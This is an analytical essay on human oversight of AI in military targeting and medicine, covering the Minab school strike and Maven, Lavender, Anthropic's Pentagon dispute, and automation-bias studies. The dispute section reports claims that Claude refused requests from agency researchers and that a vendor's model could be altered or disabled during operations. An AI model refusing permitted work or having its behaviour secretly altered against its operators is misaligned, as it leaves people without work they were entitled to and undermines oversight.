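The military label on the record may have mattered more in this failure than the age of the imagery. According to The Decoder, the New York Times found that the imagery used was seven years old. If so, it dates from about 2019, after the wall and the playground markings had appeared, and anyone who looked closely at it had a chance of noticing the school.

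CNN reported in July, citing its sources, that the targeting system had warned users that the information in some Iranian target records was years old and needed rechecking, and that senior commanders approved some of those targets anyway. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that the decision contributed directly to the school strike, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, which relayed CNN's report at greater length, adds that a record with a warning needed a senior officer's approval before it could be added to the target list.

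Analysts were updating records until the bombing began. They started with mobile targets and whatever seemed most dangerous to US forces, such as missile sites and aircraft, and left fixed sites until later. But destroying the IRGC's navy was a high priority for Centcom, so a fixed site could still be hit on the first morning even if it was low in the queue for checking.

The two investigations' accounts of the warnings are hard to reconcile. CNN's sources describe warnings that commanders bypassed. The officials in the Los Angeles Times say that some Centcom staff relied on Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and that it is unclear why they expected it to. Perhaps the warnings were in a different program from Maven, or senior officers saw them and the staff below did not. The difference matters for blame, because an officer who dismisses a warning has made a choice, whereas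 staff who wait for a warning that never comes have shown automation bias.

The UN mission concluded that the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and failed to verify it, according to *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The anonymous officials do not mention a commander in the published accounts. The two versions could both be true if someone added a new but false report to an old record.

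### What remains unknown

Several facts that would help to judge the approval have not come out:

- Who approved the target, and how long they spent on it.
- What the approving officer saw on the screen, and whether the school's own record carried one of the warnings.
- Whether anyone carried out target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable that a commander would skip this on the first day of a campaign.
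- Whether there was time to stop the second missile. A photo caption in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) mentions two strikes about 40 minutes apart, while a munitions expert told Reuters that the school and the base seemed to have been hit almost simultaneously.

### "The approval button alone"

In September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. According to Military Times, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She said the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system's recommendation. She doubted that someone supervising several AI systems at once could recognise a wrong recommendation in time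 to prevent harm.

Hegseth's statement and hers are compatible, because he was talking about who authorises a strike and she was talking about whether that person could realistically have refused. A Pentagon official came closer to her subject when he told Lyngaas that a human operator "has always been in the loop" and that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". His statement assigns the operator a role but does not address whether the operator has the means to carry it out.

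The commission opened with a story from Iraq. In 2004 an Army squad leader in Kirkuk, Nick Ellison, came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Ellison had seconds, much less time than the planners of the Iran campaign, but the panic he saw gave him a reason to doubt that the men were attacking. An officer who sees only "IRGC facility" beside a set of coordinates has no such clue, however long he looks.

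### Does faster analysis give commanders more time?

The military's case for Maven is that software should sort the information so that people can concentrate on judging it. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands Centcom, has said that AI does in seconds what used to take his planners hours or days. His predecessor, General Michael "Erik" Kurilla, said that it brings together hundreds of thousands of data points "in a more coherent fashion". If a commander has six hours before a strike and his staff need five of them to assemble the file, he has one hour to think about it. Software that assembles the file in ten minutes would give him nearly six.

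The arithmetic works only if the deadline and the number of targets stay the same, and in this war both changed. Kurilla described a system built to strike "over a thousand targets every 24 hours, with the capacity to do even more". Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the administration's demand for an overwhelming first assault shortened the time for settling the target list. Much of the time Maven saved seems to have gone into striking more targets. An essay in War on the Rocks divides 24 hours by a thousand strikes to get about 86 seconds for each decision. Actual decisions could take longer, because several officers can work at once and planners chose many first-day targets before the bombing began, but the figure gives a rough idea of how thinly a command has to spread its attention.

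It is difficult to say whether Centcom would have spared the school without Maven. Staff assembling the target list by hand would have copied the same outdated record, but they would probably have finished a shorter list, which might or might not have included the school.

Better software might have caught the mistake. Some targeting experts want each target checked automatically against public services such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing anything odd. Since the strike, Palantir has added a feature to Maven that searches the underlying intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target, and a person familiar with the work said it has already found anomalies. War on the Rocks proposes going further and having an AI system argue against every recommendation. These are good uses of AI, but each depends on a commander who will stop when the software flags a problem. If CNN's sources are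 right, commanders in February had warnings and approved the targets anyway.

### An earlier case: Lavender

Israel's war in Gaza had already raised the problem of review time. The twenty-second reviews mentioned earlier come from the journalist Yuval Abraham's April 2024 report on Lavender in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. Lavender rated how likely a person was to belong to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that early in the war the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army treated its output almost as an order. One officer said he used the twenty seconds mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

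According to the same officers, the army knew from a sample that about 10% of the people marked were not militants or had only loose connections to them. Checking for a man's voice or name could reveal only that the system had marked a woman by mistake. It would miss a male teacher, police officer or aid worker marked because of his pattern of phone contacts.

The Israeli army denied the account. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that the software was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that its orders require analysts to examine each target independently. This denial is about the software and the orders, but the officers were describing what reviewers did, and staff who are ordered to examine a target independently can still finish in 20 seconds. Settling the disagreement would require the army to publish how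 long reviewers took and how often they rejected a name, which it has not done.

The Minab site was easier to check than the people on Lavender's list. Lavender's reviewers had many people to get through, and no single check could have told them much in the time they had. Anyone with a current satellite image or a web browser could have learned that the Minab building was a school.

### What the approving officer could know and do

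Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight help to sort out the reported facts, though they cannot replace the missing ones.

The officer who approved the site almost certainly had causal power. If Antena 3's version is accurate, no one could add a record with a warning to the list without a senior officer's consent. The officer could have delayed, though this would have been unwelcome on the eve of a war.

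No public account claims that the officer knew there was a school. But an officer who saw a warning that the record was years old would have realized that he didn't know what was there now. Centcom had days to find out, while the base commander's operator in the earlier example had only five seconds to work out what was on his screen. If a basic check of one site, using a recent image and a search of public sources, took an analyst ten minutes, 21 analysts could check a thousand sites in one working day, or about 167 hours of work in total. A proper military review is slower, but the comparison suggests that a large command could have spared enough analysts to find out what was there.

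There is no evidence either way on self-control. Reporters have described a general rush, but not how tired the officer was or how many other targets he approved that day.

As for fitting intentions, no one has produced evidence that any American officer wanted to hit a school. "Expediency" suggests instead that finishing the list took priority over checking it. The UN mission found that the United States was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and acted recklessly, and it classed the attack as a war crime. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, says an investigation would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output. Such reliance seems hard to justify if the system had marked the record as unreliable.

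How much blame the officer deserves depends heavily on which leak is accurate. If he bypassed a warning, he had the power to refuse and enough knowledge to see why he should, and he deserves a good part of the blame. If he saw no warning and trusted a process that had lost most of its checks, his review was close to a formality, and more of the blame belongs to the people who designed that process.

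Palantir says that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts agree that the government is primarily responsible for the data. Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, wants to impeach Hegseth partly over the school strike. He argues that the department had months to choose its targets, so the confusion of battle is no excuse on the first day, according to Mehr News Agency's *نماینده همحزب ترامپ*, an Iranian report relaying the Associated Press. His resolution blames Hegseth for dismantling the safeguards, which would make Hegseth answerable for a decision he may never have seen.

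### Can anyone find out?

The Pentagon had built up a staff to deal with this kind of failure. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after a misidentification, and investigators were able to reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed. The following year the department adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm. About 200 people eventually worked on it, some helping to plan strikes and others assessing harm afterwards.

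Hegseth's department then cut these teams by roughly 90%. Centcom's team went from ten people to one, though it later refilled a few posts. Nobody on the team reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Officials attributed this to the cuts and to a decision to leave the team out of planning, but could not say whether a review would have caught the error. In May 2026 the department's inspector general found that funding for a platform to manage civilian-harm data had ended and that a senior steering committee had stopped meeting. Federal law still requires the Pentagon to run a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, but a former official told ProPublica that it "has no mission or mandate or budget".

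On 13 March Hegseth announced that a general from outside Centcom would lead an investigation into the strike itself, and officials say it has been all but complete for months. In October, Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon staff that the report would not be published until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg story carried by The Straits Times. The official line was that the investigation was still going on. The House committee's draft of the annual defence bill would give the committee the final report within 30 days of its completion, and the Senate's draft also seeks its release.

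Even a candid report may have gaps. It should be possible to establish who approved the record and whether it carried a warning, if the system logged both. Reconstructing why Maven recommended the site, if it did, may be much harder. Joseph Chapa, a former officer and a scholar of military ethics, told the Lantos Commission that it can be difficult to trace how complex statistical systems reached a particular recommendation. He wanted the military to ask, before relying on a system, whether anyone can audit its decisions later.

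Reporters pursued the Minab case, but Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace asked the commission how far the Pentagon is checking the accuracy of the thousands of other strikes. The department already sends Congress a yearly report on civilian casualties under Section 1057, but the law does not require it to record whether AI contributed to an incident. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed adding that requirement. The change would be modest, and the added information would be only as good as the investigations behind it, which now depend on a handful of staff.

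## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over fully autonomous weapons

On 27 February 2026, the day before the bombing of Iran began, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude, the Anthropic model that ran inside Maven. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but it had not objected to Claude helping officers choose targets. The military kept using Anthropic's models in the war, according to CNBC reporting relayed by Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

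### The contract and the demand

Much of the negotiation is on record because Anthropic sued. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin, sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which now also calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users were looser than the commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

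Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these terms. It could not see what the military typed into Claude, and it could not alter a model or shut it down once the military had installed it. If an officer had connected Claude to a drone and let it pick targets, Anthropic would have had to find out before it could complain about a broken contract.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept the two exclusions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth extended the demand to the whole industry by ordering staff to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

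Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had other vendors who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from military work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei later pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat the company as a danger to national security and its product as essential to it.

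### What the refusal covered

Amodei announced the refusal two days after the meeting, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets". He objected that current models are not reliable enough to power them and that the necessary guardrails do not exist yet. He did not call the weapons wrong in principle, and wrote that they might prove critical to national defence. He said that Anthropic had offered to help the department make such systems more reliable, and that the department had not accepted. He called partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital.

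The refusal therefore did not apply to targeting software like Maven. Claude could search intelligence, flag a building and add it to a list, as long as a person approved the strike. The two exclusions set no minimum time for that person's review, so they allowed approval after four seconds.

It is less clear how the refusal would apply to the coastal air-defence system described earlier, which picked out and shot down a missile while an operator watched. The operator had a stop button and so was not "entirely" out of the loop, but the system selected the target itself. The military terms also refer to "lethal autonomous warfare", which may not cover shooting down a missile with nobody aboard.

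Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department, too, had no wish to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to the radio station WFMD. Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about whether to put that in a contract. A contract would have bound the department more tightly than its own rules do, because Directive 3000.09 allows weapons that attack without further human approval, and the department can rewrite the directive.

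### The designation and the lawsuits

Trump issued his order at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before Hegseth's deadline. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and said no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He gave the military up to six months to switch to other suppliers.

The formal decision followed on 3 March under two laws. Section 3252 of Title 10 concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) also lets agencies exclude risky suppliers. The appeals judges who later ruled on it disagreed about whether the act requires hostile intent.

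Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, set out the reasoning in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. The government dropped this claim in court because Anthropic has no access to models the military has installed. It argued instead that a future version might contain hidden changes. Two days after the memo, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

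Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. In California, Judge Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet Section 3252's definition of a supply chain risk. But she said the department could choose whichever AI vendor it liked.

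The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority required only a reasonable finding of risk, not malice. The judges relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. Judge Lin gave a milder account of what seem to be the same incidents. It says the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. The same account says an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation, but Amodei then told the department that the company had no objection.

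The majority also thought it enough that Anthropic trains Claude and could in theory change it through updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). This reasoning could apply to almost any AI supplier. In the California case, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

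For now, the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic under FASCSA. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the Pentagon does not use Claude for "war activities". He also said that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. His account of the terms does not match Judge Lin's record, in which only the two exclusions remained in dispute.

### Who may insist on a human decision?

Judge Lin ruled on how the government may treat a company that criticises it, and the appeals court ruled on what counts as a supply chain risk, but neither court decided who may require human approval for an attack.

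The Pentagon holds that elected leaders and the law determine how the military uses its tools. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, accepts that a company may decline the government's business. But Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor creates uncertainty if it "reserves control over lawful military uses" of a product the military depends on.

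Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. If the base commander's air defence had run on Claude and she had needed such an exception at 02:13, an unelected executive would have joined the chain of command, and the missile would have landed before he answered the phone. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational role beyond its usage limits. Amodei wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the limits concern "high-level usage areas" rather than operational decisions.

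A fixed limit avoids the problem with the phone call. A helicopter maker that certifies its aircraft to lift five tonnes does not decide where the army flies, and an army that needs to lift eight tonnes can buy another one. Anthropic's argument is strongest in this form. The maker knows how its product fails, says so in advance and lets the customer go elsewhere. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier.

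But the department can judge reliability too, since it tests each Claude model before using it. Reliability also doesn't fully explain the ban on mass domestic surveillance, which Amodei called "incompatible with democratic values" even where it is legal. Unlike Amodei, a government that draws that line in the wrong place can be voted out.

The Pentagon's position also has a weakness, because the law requires very little here. Lyngaas reports that it makes commanders responsible for their targeting decisions but doesn't explicitly limit where they may use AI in the steps leading to a strike. The more detailed rules are in a directive that the Pentagon, which wants to use the weapons, wrote itself. Congress could settle the matter better than either side, and the Senate committee's draft on human judgment would be a start.

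Until then, a company can be free to refuse while the government is free to buy elsewhere. The designation went much further than that. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that no company can promise to develop AI safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They have a point, because if a company can lose all its military business by refusing one use, the military will be left with suppliers who never refuse.

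### The terms other companies accepted

Anthropic was one of four American AI companies that signed Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. By 1 May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with eight technology companies, including xAI and Google but not Anthropic, to use their AI in classified systems. Under Hegseth's January order, new contracts should contain the "any lawful use" wording.

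OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the ban on Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, dismissed as "safety theater" in a message to his staff. He later apologised for the message's tone and said it did not reflect his considered views.

The table compares Anthropic's exclusion with a contract that says only "any lawful use".

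| | Anthropic's terms | "Any lawful use" |
|---|---|---|
| Software ranks buildings and an officer approves each strike | Allowed | Allowed |
| Air defence fires by itself while an operator can stop it | Unclear | Allowed if it meets the directive's requirements |
| Drones choose and attack targets with nobody supervising | Refused | Allowed if it passes the directive's tests and senior review |
| Who can loosen the limit | Both parties, by changing the contract | Congress or, where the limit is only policy, the Pentagon |

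### Is an authorising human enough?

Rosa Villar, a doctoral candidate in international law at the University of Aberdeen, has concerns about the first row of the table. In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, she accepts that refusing to support unsupervised weapons may be ethically valuable, but objects that the refusal seems to treat the presence of an authorising human as the central safeguard.

Villar's argument starts from the laws of war. A civilian who takes part in fighting loses protection only while he is doing so, so an officer has to know what the man is doing now. Targeting software instead selects features from data, finds people or places that share them, and gives the officer a finished target profile. The officer never sees the circumstances that would give the data meaning, and his approval becomes a "nominal input". Villar does not raise this objection to software that displays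 information and leaves a person to work out what is a lawful target. She thinks armies point to the human approver to make software that recommends targets look legitimate.

The best reply is that Anthropic set a minimum and never claimed it was sufficient. Amodei argues in his statement that current models are too unreliable to attack without a person, which does not imply that any attack approved by a person is careful. Anthropic was also in a poor position to ask for more, because it couldn't see the military's prompts, let alone how long an officer looked at each target. A contract that set review times would have come much closer to the interference in operations the Pentagon complained about. The people who set the officer's workload are better able to give him time to think, and it is their job to do so.

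Villar also overstates what the software does. A target profile doesn't prevent an officer with ten minutes to spare from opening a recent satellite image. The army chose to give Lavender's reviewers much less time, reportedly about twenty seconds.

But the reply doesn't fully answer her, because Anthropic's point about reliability applies to recommendations too. If Claude makes too many mistakes to attack on its own, its recommendations are safe only when reviewers catch the mistakes. Amodei trusted in the "critical judgment" that professional troops show every day, but a rushed officer may have no chance to use it. Anthropic could have asked the Pentagon to measure how often officers reject Claude's recommendations and to share the totals. The company could have received those totals without seeing any targets or having a say in any strike.

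## Doctors who diagnose, and insurers who refuse treatment, with AI

The public does not know how often officers reject Maven's recommendations, or how often they should. Medicine has better records. A biopsy, or a tumour that appears a year after a clear scan, eventually shows whether a doctor was right, so researchers can compare how well doctors decide with and without software.

### Breast screening in Sweden

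In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) before the clinic decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. Researchers at Lund University ran the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial to learn whether software could reduce the radiologists' work without causing them to miss more cancers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or reading with AI support.

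In the AI group, commercial software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. The score determined how many radiologists read the mammogram, with one for scores of 1 to 9 and two for a score of 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas, but people still decided whom to recall.

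Breast cancer screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 per 1,000 in the other group, a difference of about 75 cancers among 53,000 women. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists in the AI group also did 44% less mammogram reading.

A higher count does not show how many cancers the screening missed, and some of the extra ones might never have caused trouble. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 of these per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. The researchers had decided in advance that the AI group's rate could be at most 20% higher. The ratio between the groups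 was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so even the upper end is just within that limit. But the interval also includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the trial did not establish the 12% cut reported in AusDoc's headline.

Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for double reading, and both methods cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on doctors who use AI, that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the treatment of harmless tumours. The trial also tested only one product in one country, but it is still unusually strong evidence that a clinic can reduce human review without missing more cancers.

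### When the software suggests the wrong rating

A much smaller experiment seems to point the other way. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. It was right on the first ten, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and wrong on 12 of the next 40.

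| Radiologists' experience | Number of readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice. They still got more than half of the cases wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The exact size of the drop is less meaningful because the AI was simulated, the readers knew that no patient depended on them, and the comparison does not show how they would have rated the same 12 mammograms with no suggestion.

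The two findings are compatible because the Swedish trial measured results across all women, while the German and Dutch team looked separately at cases where the software was wrong. Suppose an inexperienced radiologist performs exactly as in the table. If 30% of suggestions are wrong, as in the experiment's main set, she rates about 62% of mammograms correctly. If 2% are wrong, she rates 78.5% correctly, almost as many as with perfect suggestions. She is just as likely to be misled by a wrong suggestion in both cases, but a clinic where only 2% of suggestions are wrong would hardly notice.

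The software also did different jobs in the two studies. In the Swedish trial it pointed to an area of the image, which a radiologist can inspect in a few seconds, while in the experiment it supplied the conclusion. Sánchez suspects that AI helps most when its output is easy to check, though no study has tested this directly.

Software can also mislead by failing to mark a cancer. In a 2026 eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) examined 60 cases with and without AI. When the software had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI. The researchers had deliberately included many such failures, so the figures are a poor guide to how often this happens in a clinic. In the Swedish trial, a cancer missed this way would probably have appeared later as an interval cancer. Any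 harm from automation bias there was too small to raise the interval-cancer rate beyond the limit.

There is little evidence on what protects doctors from being misled by AI errors. In a small study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, experience protected them. Inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 63% of one set of readings when they worked alone, but in only 23% after the software had wrongly marked an aneurysm. The share did not change for very experienced readers, though each group's figures rest on just 30 readings.

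Dratsch suggested showing doctors how confident the software is, teaching them how it reasons, and making them feel accountable for their own decisions. Training alone may not be enough. In a 2026 trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course still reasoned worse when a language model gave them advice with deliberate errors. The trial included no untrained doctors, so it didn't test whether they would have done worse.

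In another experiment, the same bad advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much when they were told it came from a human expert as when they were told it came from AI. A hospital would therefore not remove the problem by replacing the software with a confident senior colleague.

### Does using AI erode a doctor's own skill?

A radiologist can catch the software's mistakes only if she can still read a scan without it. In *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, Gitau (2026) worries that pathologists diagnosing bone-marrow cancer may gradually lose the skill they need to classify difficult cells if they let software classify the routine ones, even though they remain formally in charge.

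The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using software to highlight suspected growths at the end of 2021. The centres used the software on some days and not on others. The researchers first compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before the centres adopted it with those done without it in the three months after.

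Before the software was installed, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when working without it, they found one in 22.4% of 648. At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more people in the second group. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. With the software on, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also lower than their original rate, although that difference could be chance.

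If the software caused the drop, some trials in its favour may also overstate its benefit. A trial at these centres that compared days with AI to days without it would show detection rising from 22.4% to 25.3% with the software, but part of that gain would exist only because the doctors had become worse without it.

But the study cannot establish the cause, because it compared two periods and other things changed between them. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI, because Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022 and the centres used the freed capacity to see patients on their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by the Science Media Centre (2025), thinks the heavier workload could explain the lower detection rate.

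Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that nobody recorded how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they look for growths. Doctors who hurry will find fewer growths even if they haven't lost any skill. Some other figures are also reassuring. The average number of advanced adenomas per patient did not change, and doctors found eight cancers afterwards compared with six before, though the cancer counts are too small to rule out harm.

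The patient mix is a weak argument for the other side. More of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas, and that change alone would be expected to raise detection. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

Later work has not confirmed it. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura, Kudo and colleagues followed one centre for three years with software in half of its examination rooms. Across 4,712 patients, detection without the software held steady, and doctors who had already been good at finding adenomas improved. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura said that studies of this question differ too much in length, patients and method for a firm conclusion. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review from September 2026, mentions a prospective trial that found neither a gain nor a loss of skill.

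Loss of skill is a plausible risk, supported so far by one study. A hospital could check for it cheaply by switching the software off on random days and recording how well its doctors do without it, which would also keep them in practice.

### Doctors and language models

Working out why a 60-year-old has lost weight, and what to do about it, is a broader task than finding a growth on a screen, because a doctor must weigh many possibilities. Language models now do well on written tests of this broader kind.

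*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2025) is a randomised trial in which 92 doctors were asked how they would manage the patients in five written cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4, an OpenAI model, scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with only ordinary reference sources, and spent about two minutes longer on each case. GPT-4 alone scored about as well as the doctors who used it, but the uncertainty is wide enough that either could really be several points better.

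An earlier trial by the same group, from 2024, was less encouraging. Fifty doctors diagnosed patients from written cases. According to Sánchez, their median score was 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, a difference that could easily be chance, while GPT-4 scored 92% by itself. The researchers suggested that it helped so little because some doctors asked it poor questions, or kept their first impression when its answer differed, but they did not test either explanation.

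If these doctors dismissed good advice, they trusted the software too little, whereas the radiologists who accepted wrong ratings trusted it too much. To improve on the software, a reviewer has to accept its correct answers and reject its wrong ones, which is hard without being able to tell them apart independently.

Both trials used a model from 2023, and newer models are much stronger. The trials also used cases that were already written up. A real patient may not mention that she stopped taking her tablets, and finding this out is a large part of the doctor's work before any diagnosis begins. A high score on written cases therefore doesn't show that the model could replace the doctor in a clinic, but it does make it harder to assume that a doctor's final review will improve the model's answer.

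### The World Health Organization's position

The World Health Organization (WHO) includes a principle of human autonomy in its non-binding guidance, which Gitau quotes as stating that "the final decision should remain with humans". The EU's AI Act legally requires human oversight of high-risk medical AI, but a July 2026 amendment postponed the requirement to August 2028 for software built into most medical devices.

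If a model diagnoses better alone than with a doctor's help, the WHO's rule could lead to some patients being misdiagnosed. One reply is that software fails in ways its test scores don't show. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers finally tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor who examines each patient can keep a false alert from leading to unnecessary treatment.

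But this example also shows the limits of the WHO's rule. Doctors had been making the final decisions, and none of them could see that the program was failing, because each saw only a few alerts at a time. To detect the failure, someone at the hospital had to count the alerts across all the doctors.

The rule also fits badly with some machines that already work alone. Sánchez describes a system that examines photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes, without a specialist checking its results. In a trial of 900 people, it detected 87.2% of those with the eye disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. A doctor still treats the people it refers, but for someone it wrongly clears, its result may be final until the next examination. Where eye specialists are scarce, the alternative might be no examination. A sensible reading of the WHO's position would allow such a system,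 provided that somebody measures its errors and patients can ask for a person.

### Who is liable when the recommendation is wrong?

A doctor does not escape liability by blaming the software. In a negligence claim, courts generally ask whether the doctor gave the care a competent colleague would have. In 2019, the law professors Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen analyzed how this standard applies under American law to doctors who use AI.

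| What the software recommends | Doctor follows it | Doctor rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Usual treatment, which is right for this patient | No harm | Probably liable for the harm |
| Usual treatment, which is wrong for this patient | Probably not liable | No harm |
| Unusual treatment, which is right for this patient | No harm | Probably not liable |
| Unusual treatment, which is wrong for this patient | Probably liable for the harm | No harm |

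Suppose software recommends twice the normal dose of a blood thinner. A doctor who prescribes it and causes a bleed risks being held liable, because a careful colleague would have prescribed the normal dose unless there was a good reason not to. If the higher dose was right, but the doctor prescribes the normal one and the patient has a stroke, she probably has a defence. The legally safest course for her is to use AI only to confirm what she would have done anyway, which wastes much of its value when its recommendation is better than her own judgment.

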